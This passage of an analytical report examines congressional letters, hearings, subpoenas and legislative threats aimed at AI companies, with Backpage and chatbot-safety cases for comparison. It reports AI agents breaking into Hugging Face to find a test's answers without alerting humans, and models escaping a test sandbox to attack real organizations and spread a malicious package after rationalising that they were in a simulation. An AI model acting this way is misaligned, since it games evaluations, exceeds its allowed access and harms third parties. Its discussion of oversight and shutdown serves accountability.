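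Members asked both companies what they still did not know about the incidents. This question is useful, though it looks like one of the vaguest, because a company that claims to know everything risks being contradicted if outsiders find more. Within days of OpenAI's reply, *The New York Times* and independent researchers had reported further activity by the company's agents, including nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website.

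### The August letters and the replies

The letter to OpenAI contained 23 numbered questions, and the letter to Anthropic contained a separate set of 17. Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the OpenAI letter, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic letter, which had no other signers. In both letters, the members set a deadline of August 24 and asked the company to release its logs, the detailed records of what the models did.

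The two companies had different incidents to explain. OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Anthropic had found three incidents in which its models reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside company, Irregular, and broke into real organizations' systems. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

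Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on August 31, according to Casar's follow-up letter to the company (Casar, 2026). Casar's office linked to both replies in a press release. The table relies mainly on his follow-up letters, so it largely reflects the judgment of the person who asked the questions.

| What the members asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
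| Public release of the logs | Withheld | Withheld |
| A timeline | Answered mostly by pointing to published reports | Partly answered; the first incident was in April, and the review that found it began on July 23 |
| How often models had acted outside their limits in the past year | Not answered; a footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June | Not answered |
| Whether the company had found every unauthorized action | Not answered | Not fully answered |
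| Whether anyone had warned the company | Reply left out warnings from two employees, members later wrote | Not fully answered |
| The exact task the models received | Not released, though published reports described it | Not fully answered |
| How the company had classified the models under its safety framework | Not answered | Not asked |
| Evidence beyond the models' written reasoning | Not asked in this form | Partly answered; the company described experiments but gave few results |
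| Steps to prevent a repeat | Answered in general terms | Casar listed no gap |
| A commitment to guarantee no repeat | Not answered | Not answered |

OpenAI's answer about prevention made headlines. The company wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities," according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company also said it would monitor its models' actions more closely and had made it harder for them to reach the internet during safety tests.

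Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in a public report released on August 26. At that point, an automated alert went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity themselves if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The members therefore obtained a restatement of an existing plan, though OpenAI did report a working central shutdown system in November.

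On September 2, Casar told both companies that their replies were insufficient. He was right about the questions whose answers were easiest to check. Neither company said how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their limits, although OpenAI acknowledged earlier cases in a footnote. OpenAI also didn't say how it had classified the models, which should have been easy to look up. These omissions are more informative than the silence on guarantees, which a careful lawyer would have advised anyway.

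Casar's case for releasing the logs was weaker. OpenAI had let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach, and Casar correctly replied that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. But logs of a successful break-in may contain passwords, other companies' data and working attack methods, so the members' request to make them public gave both companies a defensible reason to refuse. A request to let committee staff read the logs in private would have been harder to turn down.

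OpenAI's reply also pointed to reports that supplied much of the alarming detail in Casar's follow-up. They showed that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents coordinating with one another had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that none had alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests had continued both times. OpenAI had disclosed a lot about this incident but very little about how often similar incidents happened.

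Anthropic disclosed less, and Casar (2026) wrote that the company had failed to fully answer most of the questions. Anthropic did confirm that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that it had begun checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. It also described a model that correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Question 16 therefore looks well chosen, because Anthropic's explanation depends on whether that belief was genuine.

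Casar wrote to two companies at once, so he could compare them. It is harder for a company to dismiss a politician's standard as unrealistic when a competitor has already met it. In his follow-up to Anthropic, Casar noted that OpenAI had published a full technical report and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. He asked whether Anthropic would do the same, and by what date it would publish a report of similar depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, had already announced plans for an independent review with METR.

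Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full. His next letter to OpenAI, dated October 29, concerned its employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had signed it and that answers to its 11 sets of questions were due on November 13. OpenAI had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

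OpenAI said it had fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. The members asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Nobody could check such a promise without a definition of "safety information", because the dispute was about which information employees may share.

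The August questions also proved useful in the October letter. In August the members had asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI of the risk. *The New York Times* later reported that, months before the breach, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In October the members could point out that OpenAI's reply of August 31 had not mentioned these warnings. Casar had not listed this question among the gaps in September, so it seems the omission became visible only after the newspaper reported the warnings.

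The members also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of those models from September 20 to October 1. If that was the pause they meant, it had ended four weeks before they wrote. The members should have first asked whether the pause was still in effect.

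### The Senate letters of September

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, each wrote to Altman on September 9. Blumenthal asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24. Hawley asked 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents and set a deadline of October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

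Blumenthal (2026) asked several questions that people outside OpenAI could help answer. One was whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Both groups would know, so a false denial would be risky. He also asked when OpenAI had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of that committee's recommendations. Board records should show both. His question about why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra when it knew the model was harder to monitor was less precise. The company could answer it by defending its decision in general terms.

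Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given the investigators data on a single week, but Casar wrote that they could examine data from June 26 to July 13. An aide should settle a discrepancy like this before the letter goes out, because a company will readily use its reply to correct a mistake instead of answering the questions.

Hawley's letter mattered more because he chairs a subcommittee and announced a formal investigation. He also asked for internal communications, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Such messages are often more revealing than written answers because employees wrote them before Congress asked questions. With OpenAI's timeline already public, The Next Web suggested that the most useful remaining questions were why the company restarted the tests on July 8, who authorized the restart, and whether anyone passed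 on a warning sign that staff saw in late May.

A subpoena could have followed Hawley's letter, but he may not have been able to issue one himself. In 2025 the Senate gave the chair of its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee the power to issue subpoenas alone, which is unusual in that chamber, according to Bloomberg Law (2025). Hawley's subcommittee belongs to that committee, whose chair is Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican. If Paul was willing to sign, Hawley needed no Democratic votes. A company deciding how seriously to take the letter would therefore have wanted to know what Paul thought of it.

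OpenAI gave both parties the same public response. A spokesperson called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and said the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Numbered questions are meant to get more specific answers than this.

On the day the two senators wrote, OpenAI was asking Congress for national safety rules that would include a duty to give written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Nine days earlier, it had declined to tell House members how often that had happened. OpenAI could have given the number without a law requiring it. Its two positions are still compatible, since a company may be willing to report only if its competitors must report too.

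Hawley will lose his chair on January 3, so OpenAI had some reason to delay. But delay is risky, because Blumenthal will be in the majority from January and a Democratic chair could take over Hawley's questions. Hawley and Blumenthal work together on AI. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026).

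### Two earlier letters

In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask about its safety promises and its agreements with staff. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led the letter. Democrats Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner also signed it, as did Angus King, a Maine independent. Employees had warned that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its latest model, and anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

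OpenAI replied about two weeks before the August 13 deadline. It said it had dropped the terms that barred former employees from criticizing the company and a provision that let it cancel their vested shares. The answer was useful because former employees could check it against their own paperwork, even though OpenAI had made the change in May, before the senators wrote.

The senators' other main question was about a promise that CDO Magazine's *US Senators Seek Clarification from OpenAI on AI Safety and Employment Practices* describes as a commitment to devote 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to AI safety research. The original promise, made in July 2023, covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount would become a much smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more computers.

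OpenAI reaffirmed the commitment and said it had always meant it to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. This made the promise harder to check, since the company could decide which work counted as safety. The senators would have learned more by asking how much computing power OpenAI had set aside, how much it had used so far and on which projects.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, got a much quicker result from Google in 2025. On October 30 she wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of small AI models that developers can download and adapt. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and cited links that did not support it. Blackburn called this defamation, asked how it had happened and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control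 it.

Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The company said AI Studio was for developers and that it had seen other people using Gemma there to ask factual questions. It did not say it removed Gemma because of the letter, although the timing strongly suggests it did. Developers could still use Gemma through other channels, so the removal changed who could easily reach the model, but Google did not show that the model had become more accurate.

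Blackburn had several advantages over the House members. She could describe the harm in one sentence, the false answer was on record, and Google could easily respond by removing one model from one website. Casar was asking companies to expose records that might help people sue them. A quick response to a letter may therefore reflect how easy the request was to meet more than how much pressure the member applied.

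### When a letter becomes coercion

Under the First Amendment, officials can use criticism and persuasion to get a private company to suppress speech, but they can't threaten to punish it for refusing. Two recent cases show where courts draw the line. In both, the plaintiffs were those whose speech the pressure was meant to affect, not the companies that received it.

*Kennedy v. Warren* arose from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent to Amazon's chief executive in September 2021. She complained that Amazon's search results were promoting misinformation about COVID-19 and named one book as an example. She called the company's conduct "potentially unlawful" and asked for a review of its algorithms within 14 days. The book's authors and publisher sued, along with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had written the foreword. They asked the court to order Warren to retract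 the letter and stop sending similar ones.

In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to grant that order while the case continued. It considered four things:

- **The wording and tone.** Warren used strong language, but the court read the letter as an attempt to persuade.
- **The official's power over the company.** A single senator could not penalize Amazon on her own.
- **How the company understood the message.** There was no evidence that Amazon had taken it as a threat.
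- **Any mention of consequences.** Warren did not say that anything would happen to Amazon if it refused.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024, involved an official with far more direct power. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, but the case was at an early stage and the Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. It used similar factors and stressed that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official with direct authority over them.

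Most AI safety letters are clearly persuasion rather than coercion. When members ask how a model broke into another company or whether anyone was monitoring it, they are asking about security, not trying to silence a point of view. Blackburn's letter came closer to coercion, because she objected to what a model had written and told Google to take it down. But the output was a false accusation of a crime, she could not penalize Google on her own, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, her letter would probably count as persuasion too.

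The same words could carry more legal risk after January, when some members who wrote from a powerless minority will be running committees. A chair can still demand facts and propose laws. The risk comes from linking a demand about a model's opinions to an unrelated punishment, such as telling a company that an investigation will end if its chatbot stops criticizing a politician. A letter is safer if it sticks to the company's conduct and doesn't offer to trade one matter for another.

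## Hearings and subpoenas

When a company answers a letter from Congress, its lawyers can skip a question. At a hearing, a member can immediately repeat a question that the witness avoids, and the exchange goes into a public record that reporters, courts and later Congresses can quote. Congress can then subpoena the emails and test records behind the testimony.

### What a hearing adds

A witness who lies to a committee can face up to five years in prison even without taking an oath, because the false-statements law that covers replies to a committee investigation also covers unsworn testimony. Swearing in the witness adds the possibility of a perjury charge, but the Congressional Research Service notes that enough members must be in the room when the witness lies. House committees need at least two, and almost all Senate committees need one. A House chair should therefore confirm that another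 member is present before asking the most important question.

A separate law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a committee's inquiry, including by concealing, altering or destroying documents. An AI company could break this law by deleting a model's logs to keep them from a committee.

Congress cannot prosecute these crimes itself. A committee can refer a case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, and from January 2027 Democratic chairs will send their referrals to a department that answers to President Trump. Executives may worry more about private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, who can use the testimony to build their own cases.

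Witnesses have fewer protections at a hearing than at a criminal trial. They have no right to call or cross-examine other witnesses, and some committees forbid witnesses' lawyers to coach them. The Fifth Amendment still lets witnesses refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A corporation has no such right, so a committee can demand a company's records even if its executives refuse to answer.

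Committees can also question people privately in depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath. The committee's lawyers can ask the questions without any member present, and House rules give the majority and minority equal time. Depositions are often better than public hearings for establishing who knew what and when, because an engineer may speak more freely without cameras. Staff can also use them to find out which witnesses are worth calling in public.

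The House's standing rules give only the Oversight committee the power to take depositions. The current House extended that power to every other standing committee except Rules, but the extension ends with this Congress. Democrats will have to renew it in January if they want committees such as Homeland Security or Energy and Commerce to depose AI company staff.

### What AI executives have told Congress

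Sam Altman's first appearance is still the best known. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. He also proposed tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself, and audits by independent experts. Senators were so friendly to him that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

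Two years later, Sam Altman took a different view. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release a model would be disastrous for the US lead in AI. The Next Web reported that he went to Washington in June 2026 and told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approvals. By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules on testing and incident reports that would still let it release a model without a license.

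Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind, including Chinese competition, and any senator can use the 2023 transcript to ask him about them. But he had only given Congress advice, which didn't commit OpenAI to anything. A senator who wanted a commitment could have asked whether OpenAI would admit independent auditors by a certain date, even if Congress didn't pass a law.

In November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss Chinese hackers' use of the company's Claude model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified instead on December 17. A technical witness can often explain an incident better than a chief executive, but has less authority to promise that the company will change.

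### How hearings fail

A practiced witness can use up two of a House member's five minutes on one answer, and the next member often moves to another subject. On a committee with 40 members, a hearing therefore runs for a few hours with hardly any follow-up questions. House rules partly address this by allowing a committee to let selected members or its staff question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total for the two parties. But members rarely like giving up their time on camera, so a chair has to arrange this beforehand.

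The choice of witnesses can largely determine a hearing's outcome. The four witnesses at the May 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race," were executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, all of which stood to gain from faster AI development. Senators could still ask hard questions, but no witness had a reason to contradict another's answer.

Some members use their time to make a speech, which leaves less time for the witness to answer questions. Others ask whether a company takes safety seriously, and any witness will say yes. The more useful questions are as narrow as those in a good letter, and the member asking them should already know part of the answer.

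Many hearings end with a witness promising to "get back to" a senator. Members can send written questions afterwards, and the answers usually go into the record, but the company faces no automatic penalty for being late or vague. Committee staff have to list each promise that day, set a deadline and decide how to respond if the company misses it. A chair's options can include a subpoena.

### From subpoena to contempt

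A subpoena requires a committee vote or the chair's signature. The chairs of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and its parent, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can each sign one alone. Richard Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee and chaired it in 2023 and 2024. If he becomes chair again in January, he would only have to notify the Republicans before subpoenaing the records he asked OpenAI about in September.

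Committee staff then serve the subpoena, often by sending it to lawyers who have agreed to accept it for the company. It states what testimony or documents the company must provide and by when. The company and the committee usually then negotiate. The company may ask for more time, offer some of the documents or object that a request is too broad, and the committee can narrow the request or overrule the objection.

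A company generally can't ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena in advance. To challenge it, the company has to refuse to comply and then make its case when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. The rule is looser when someone else holds the records. If a committee subpoenaed a cloud provider for OpenAI's files, OpenAI could sue the provider to stop it from handing them over.

If the company still refuses, the committee can vote to recommend contempt proceedings. Few businesses let a dispute reach that stage. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) observed that most private companies cannot bear the bad publicity of a contempt proceeding.

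Congress then has two practical ways to enforce the subpoena:

- **Criminal contempt.** The full House or Senate normally votes to send the case to a US attorney, who can seek an indictment. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The statute says the prosecutor has a duty to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department maintains that it can decline.
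- **Civil enforcement.** Congress asks a federal court to order the company to comply. A company that defies the order is then in contempt of court, which judges can punish without waiting for a prosecutor.

*Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) notes that criminal contempt punishes a refusal but does not necessarily produce the documents. A person who hands them over after a conviction remains guilty. Civil enforcement suits a committee that mainly wants information, and it does not depend on the Justice Department, which Democrats will care about in 2027.

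Subpoenas are easier to issue in the House than in the Senate, and House committee chairs can sue to enforce them without a floor vote if a group of House leaders authorizes it. But no statute expressly gives the House a right to sue. In a case over testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a House committee had standing to sue, but the parties settled before the full court could decide whether the House also needed a statute. The Senate has had such a statute since 1978, though the full Senate must pass a resolution to use it.

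A third method, inherent contempt, lets either chamber arrest a witness and hold them until they comply or the Congress ends. Neither chamber has used it since 1935, according to *House Practice*, the House's guide to its procedures, so an AI executive is very unlikely to face it.

#### The limits in McGrain and Watkins

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel private citizens to testify because it needs that power to legislate well. The Senate was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal, and it ordered his brother Mally, a private citizen, to testify. A lower court thought the Senate was really trying to put the attorney general on trial, but the Supreme Court presumed that the Senate wanted the information to help it legislate, because it could pass a law on the subject.

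AI companies are therefore unlikely to succeed in arguing that Congress has no authority to investigate their test failures, because Congress could plainly pass a law on how companies contain their models or report incidents. The committee does not need a pending bill to investigate, and courts will generally not examine whether its members had political motives.

In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction because the House Un-American Activities Committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell whether its questions were relevant. The witness, a union organizer named John Watkins, had answered questions about himself but refused to name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court also said that Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure."

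A chair can avoid this mistake by defining the subject in an opening statement and explaining a question's relevance if the witness objects. The committee's purpose must also be legislative, and in 2020 the Court repeated that a committee may not use subpoenas to try someone for a crime. Bernie Sanders has said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face violated federal law, but a committee that subpoenas the company should say that it is considering legislation, such as a duty to report such incidents, rather than trying to prove OpenAI guilty.

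Pending lawsuits are weak grounds for refusing to answer Congress. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt conviction of a witness in the same oil scandal who had said he would save his evidence for the courts. OpenAI therefore could not refuse a subpoena just because states are also investigating it.

The First Amendment restricts committees too, although the Supreme Court has never used it to strike down a congressional subpoena. Opposition within Congress sometimes protects a witness when the courts might not. In 1971 the president of CBS, Frank Stanton, refused to hand over unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. A House committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend contempt, but the full House sent the matter back to the committee after members warned of a chilling effect on the press.

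### Backpage, 2015 to 2017

The Senate's investigation of Backpage is the fullest recent example of these steps against an online company. Backpage ran classified advertisements, including a large section for adult services, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children linked Backpage to most of the reports of suspected child trafficking that the center received from the public. The company said it led the industry in screening ads. In 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, asked to see how the screening worked.

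Backpage refused, so in October 2015 the subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents. He argued that the First Amendment protected them. Portman and McCaskill overruled him in a 19-page opinion, but the company would not even search for the records. Ferrer was also under subpoena to attend a hearing on November 19, but he did not appear.

The investigators looked for evidence elsewhere. They found that Backpage had outsourced some of its screening to moderators in India, and they got emails from the California company that managed them. Portman described the emails in a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Directing Senate Legal Counsel to Bring a Civil Action* (2016). Moderators had removed words and images that revealed an illegal transaction and then published the rest of the ad. One email told them to delete an ad only if they were "really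 very sure" the person in it was underage. A committee investigating an AI company could similarly seek records from its outside testers, contractors and cloud providers.

On February 10, 2016, the parent committee voted unanimously to begin civil contempt proceedings, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, McCaskill Win Bipartisan Committee Vote to Hold 'Backpage' Website Accountable* (2016). The full Senate approved the lawsuit 96 to 0 on March 17, the first time in more than 20 years that it had gone to court over a subpoena. In August a federal judge ordered Ferrer to comply, and he eventually turned over some of the documents.

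Backpage closed its US adult section on January 9, 2017, the night before its executives were due to testify about the subcommittee's findings. Fortune's *Backpage.com Shuts Down its Adult Section After Government Pressure* (2017) attributed the closure to a campaign by state and federal officials. No court had required the closure, and on the same day the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that protected the company from a suit by trafficking victims, according to the ABA Journal's *Backpage shuts down adult ads after report alleges content editing*. At the hearing, the Backpage witnesses invoked the Fifth Amendment, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute.

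After Backpage closed its adult section, the same ads soon appeared in its dating section, WORLD's *Despite censorship claims, Backpage doing business as usual* reported. Techdirt's *Backpage Kills Adult Ads On The Same Day* (2017) accused the senators of grandstanding. It argued that closing a similar section on Craigslist years earlier had only moved the trade to other sites, including Backpage, and had deprived the police of a cooperative partner.

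Portman had told the Senate that his purpose was "absolutely not to shut down any particular company." He wanted facts for legislation, and the investigation did better by that standard. It produced a detailed public report, and senators later requested a criminal investigation. In March 2018 Congress passed a law that made it easier to sue and prosecute websites that facilitate sex trafficking, and in April federal authorities seized the whole site.

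By May 2017 the subcommittee had finished its work and no longer wanted to enforce the subpoena, as Judge Tatel (2017) explained in the appeals court's opinion. The court dismissed Ferrer's appeal as moot and set aside the lower court's rulings, including one on when a company can withhold its lawyers' advice from Congress (Inside Political Law, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations*, 2017). An AI company could therefore fight over the same question again.

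Portman and McCaskill had advantages that an AI committee may lack. Both parties supported them, the alleged harm was easy to understand, and they had subpoena power from the start. Even so, about 15 months passed between the October subpoena and the final hearing, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

### The request to Speaker Johnson

House Democrats did not have that power when they asked for sworn testimony on August 10, 2026. In their letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies and with independent experts. They wanted to know what had caused the recent security incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat.

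The letter had 19 signers, ten fewer than the one sent to OpenAI the same day. It did not name the executives or suggest a committee. It also brought up mass unemployment, a serious subject that would need different witnesses and could easily take over a hearing about security. A narrower request, for one hearing on how two companies had lost control of their models, would have been harder for Johnson to dismiss as an attack on the industry.

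The request does not seem to have produced the testimony the members wanted. Casar was still writing to the companies for answers in September and October. The members did get press coverage, and the record of their request will help them justify hearings of their own in 2027.

Some of the lawmakers calling for a hearing with AI chief executives will soon be better placed to hold one. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, who led the letter with Casar, is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). If she becomes its chair, she can schedule the hearing herself. Whether the companies send their chief executives may depend on the full committee's chair being ready to sign a subpoena.

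### Chatbots and minors

Companies changed their products more visibly when Congress took up the safety of children who talk to chatbots. The dispute began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She said one of its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. Congress became heavily involved in August 2025, when Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

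| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 14, 2025 | Reuters publishes its report; Meta says it has already removed the passages |
| August 15 | Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta and asks for documents by September 19 |
| August 26 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| August 29 | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussion of self-harm with teenagers |
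| September 2 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots |
| September 16 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate; OpenAI announces further protections for teenagers |
| September 29 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts safety rules for companion chatbots |
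| October 28 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act |
| October 29 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| November 25 | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |

Hawley ran both the inquiry and the hearing as chair of a Judiciary subcommittee on crime. Garcia testified on September 16 alongside Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. The other two witnesses came from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the American Psychological Association. The parents described what the chatbots had written to their children, which no company could dismiss as a hypothetical risk. But no AI company testified, so senators could not ask what the companies had known or why they had not acted sooner.

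Hours before the parents spoke, Altman said OpenAI would build a system to estimate each user's age and give those under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. That version would not flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in a creative writing exercise. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach their parents and, in an emergency, the authorities.

The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted something to show on the day of the hearing, but the hearing probably doesn't explain the whole policy. OpenAI had promised parental controls two weeks earlier, a week after the Raines sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had just demanded information about the same risks. Unlike Hawley's letter to Meta, the agency's orders were legally binding.

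The age system took longer, and OpenAI began introducing it for ordinary ChatGPT accounts in January 2026, four months after the announcement. Its value depends on how often it mistakes a child for an adult. The parental controls work only if parent and child link their accounts, and the child can later undo the link, although the parent is notified.

Meta had deleted the worst passages before Hawley wrote, so his inquiry cannot have caused the deletion. Meta's August changes came two weeks after his letter, and the company called them temporary. In January 2026 it went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters everywhere until it had built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant.

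Character.AI made the largest change, because open-ended conversation was its main product. It first limited teenagers to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed their access and offered them interactive stories with more fixed choices. It also introduced age checks. The company announced the changes one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, but cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. It was also defending several lawsuits. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, as did Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders.

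The GUARD Act would make some of these voluntary steps mandatory. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and remind users that the chatbot is not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it with senators from both parties, so the next election would not necessarily end support for it.

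The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the age checks. It argues that adults would have to give up identity documents or other personal data to use an ordinary chatbot, and that teenagers would lose a useful source of information. The objection is weaker against Character.AI's own ban, because people who dislike one app's age checks can use another app. They would have far fewer alternatives under a federal requirement.

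## Threatening legislation and making the threat believable

Unlike a subpoena, which can make an AI company explain what it did, a law can make the company build or release its models differently. Legislators who lack the votes to pass a law can still threaten one. The company must then choose between changing now, on its own terms, and waiting for Congress to set the terms. The threat works only if the company believes Congress may carry it out. In early September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that might have let the government block unsafe models, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

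### What a threat is worth to a company

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might regulate themselves to avoid a law. To win a law, people have to inform themselves, organize and lobby. If companies improve enough on their own, the extra benefit of a law may no longer justify that effort, and the companies face milder restraints than Congress would have imposed. The paper is about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any industry that fears regulation.

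Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, described legislators as more active. He examined ten cases and treated each threat as both a warning and an offer, because the legislator implicitly promises to drop the law if the company complies.

Four numbers are enough for a simple version of the company's calculation. Suppose a law would cost the company L and a voluntary step would cost it c. The chance of the law is p₀ if the company does nothing and p₁ if it takes the step. The step pays when

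(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

In a hypothetical case, a law would cost a company $400 million, and a step that makes the law less likely to pass would cost $50 million. If the step cuts the chance of the law from 30% to 10%, it saves the company an expected $80 million (20% of $400 million), so the company takes it. If the step cuts the chance only from 12% to 8%, it saves an expected $16 million, so the company does nothing.

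With these costs, the step has to lower the chance of the law passing by at least 12.5 percentage points. If the chance starts at 12%, the threat won't work, because even removing it completely would save the company only $48 million. A threat can also fail because the law looks too certain. If Congress will pass it whatever the company does, p₁ equals p₀ and the company gains nothing from the step. The company has to believe both that the law may pass and that complying will help to prevent it. Bernie Sanders's August demand for a pause was weak in this respect, because a company that paused had little reason to think it would escape the permanent ban on superintelligence that he proposed in September.

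A voluntary step can also make the eventual law milder. If the chance of a law passing stays at 30% but its cost to the company falls from $400 million to $200 million, the company saves $60 million on average, which more than pays for the step. This gives companies a reason to propose their own rules when they think some law is likely.

A drastic bill can put some pressure on companies even if it will almost certainly fail. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. If such a law would cost a company $40 billion, lowering its chance of passing by a quarter of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. But nobody can measure a change that small, and executives may treat the chance as zero.

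### Why companies wait for each other

A law would cover the whole industry, so every company benefits when one of them makes a law less likely. Each would rather leave that work to the others, which economists call free-riding.

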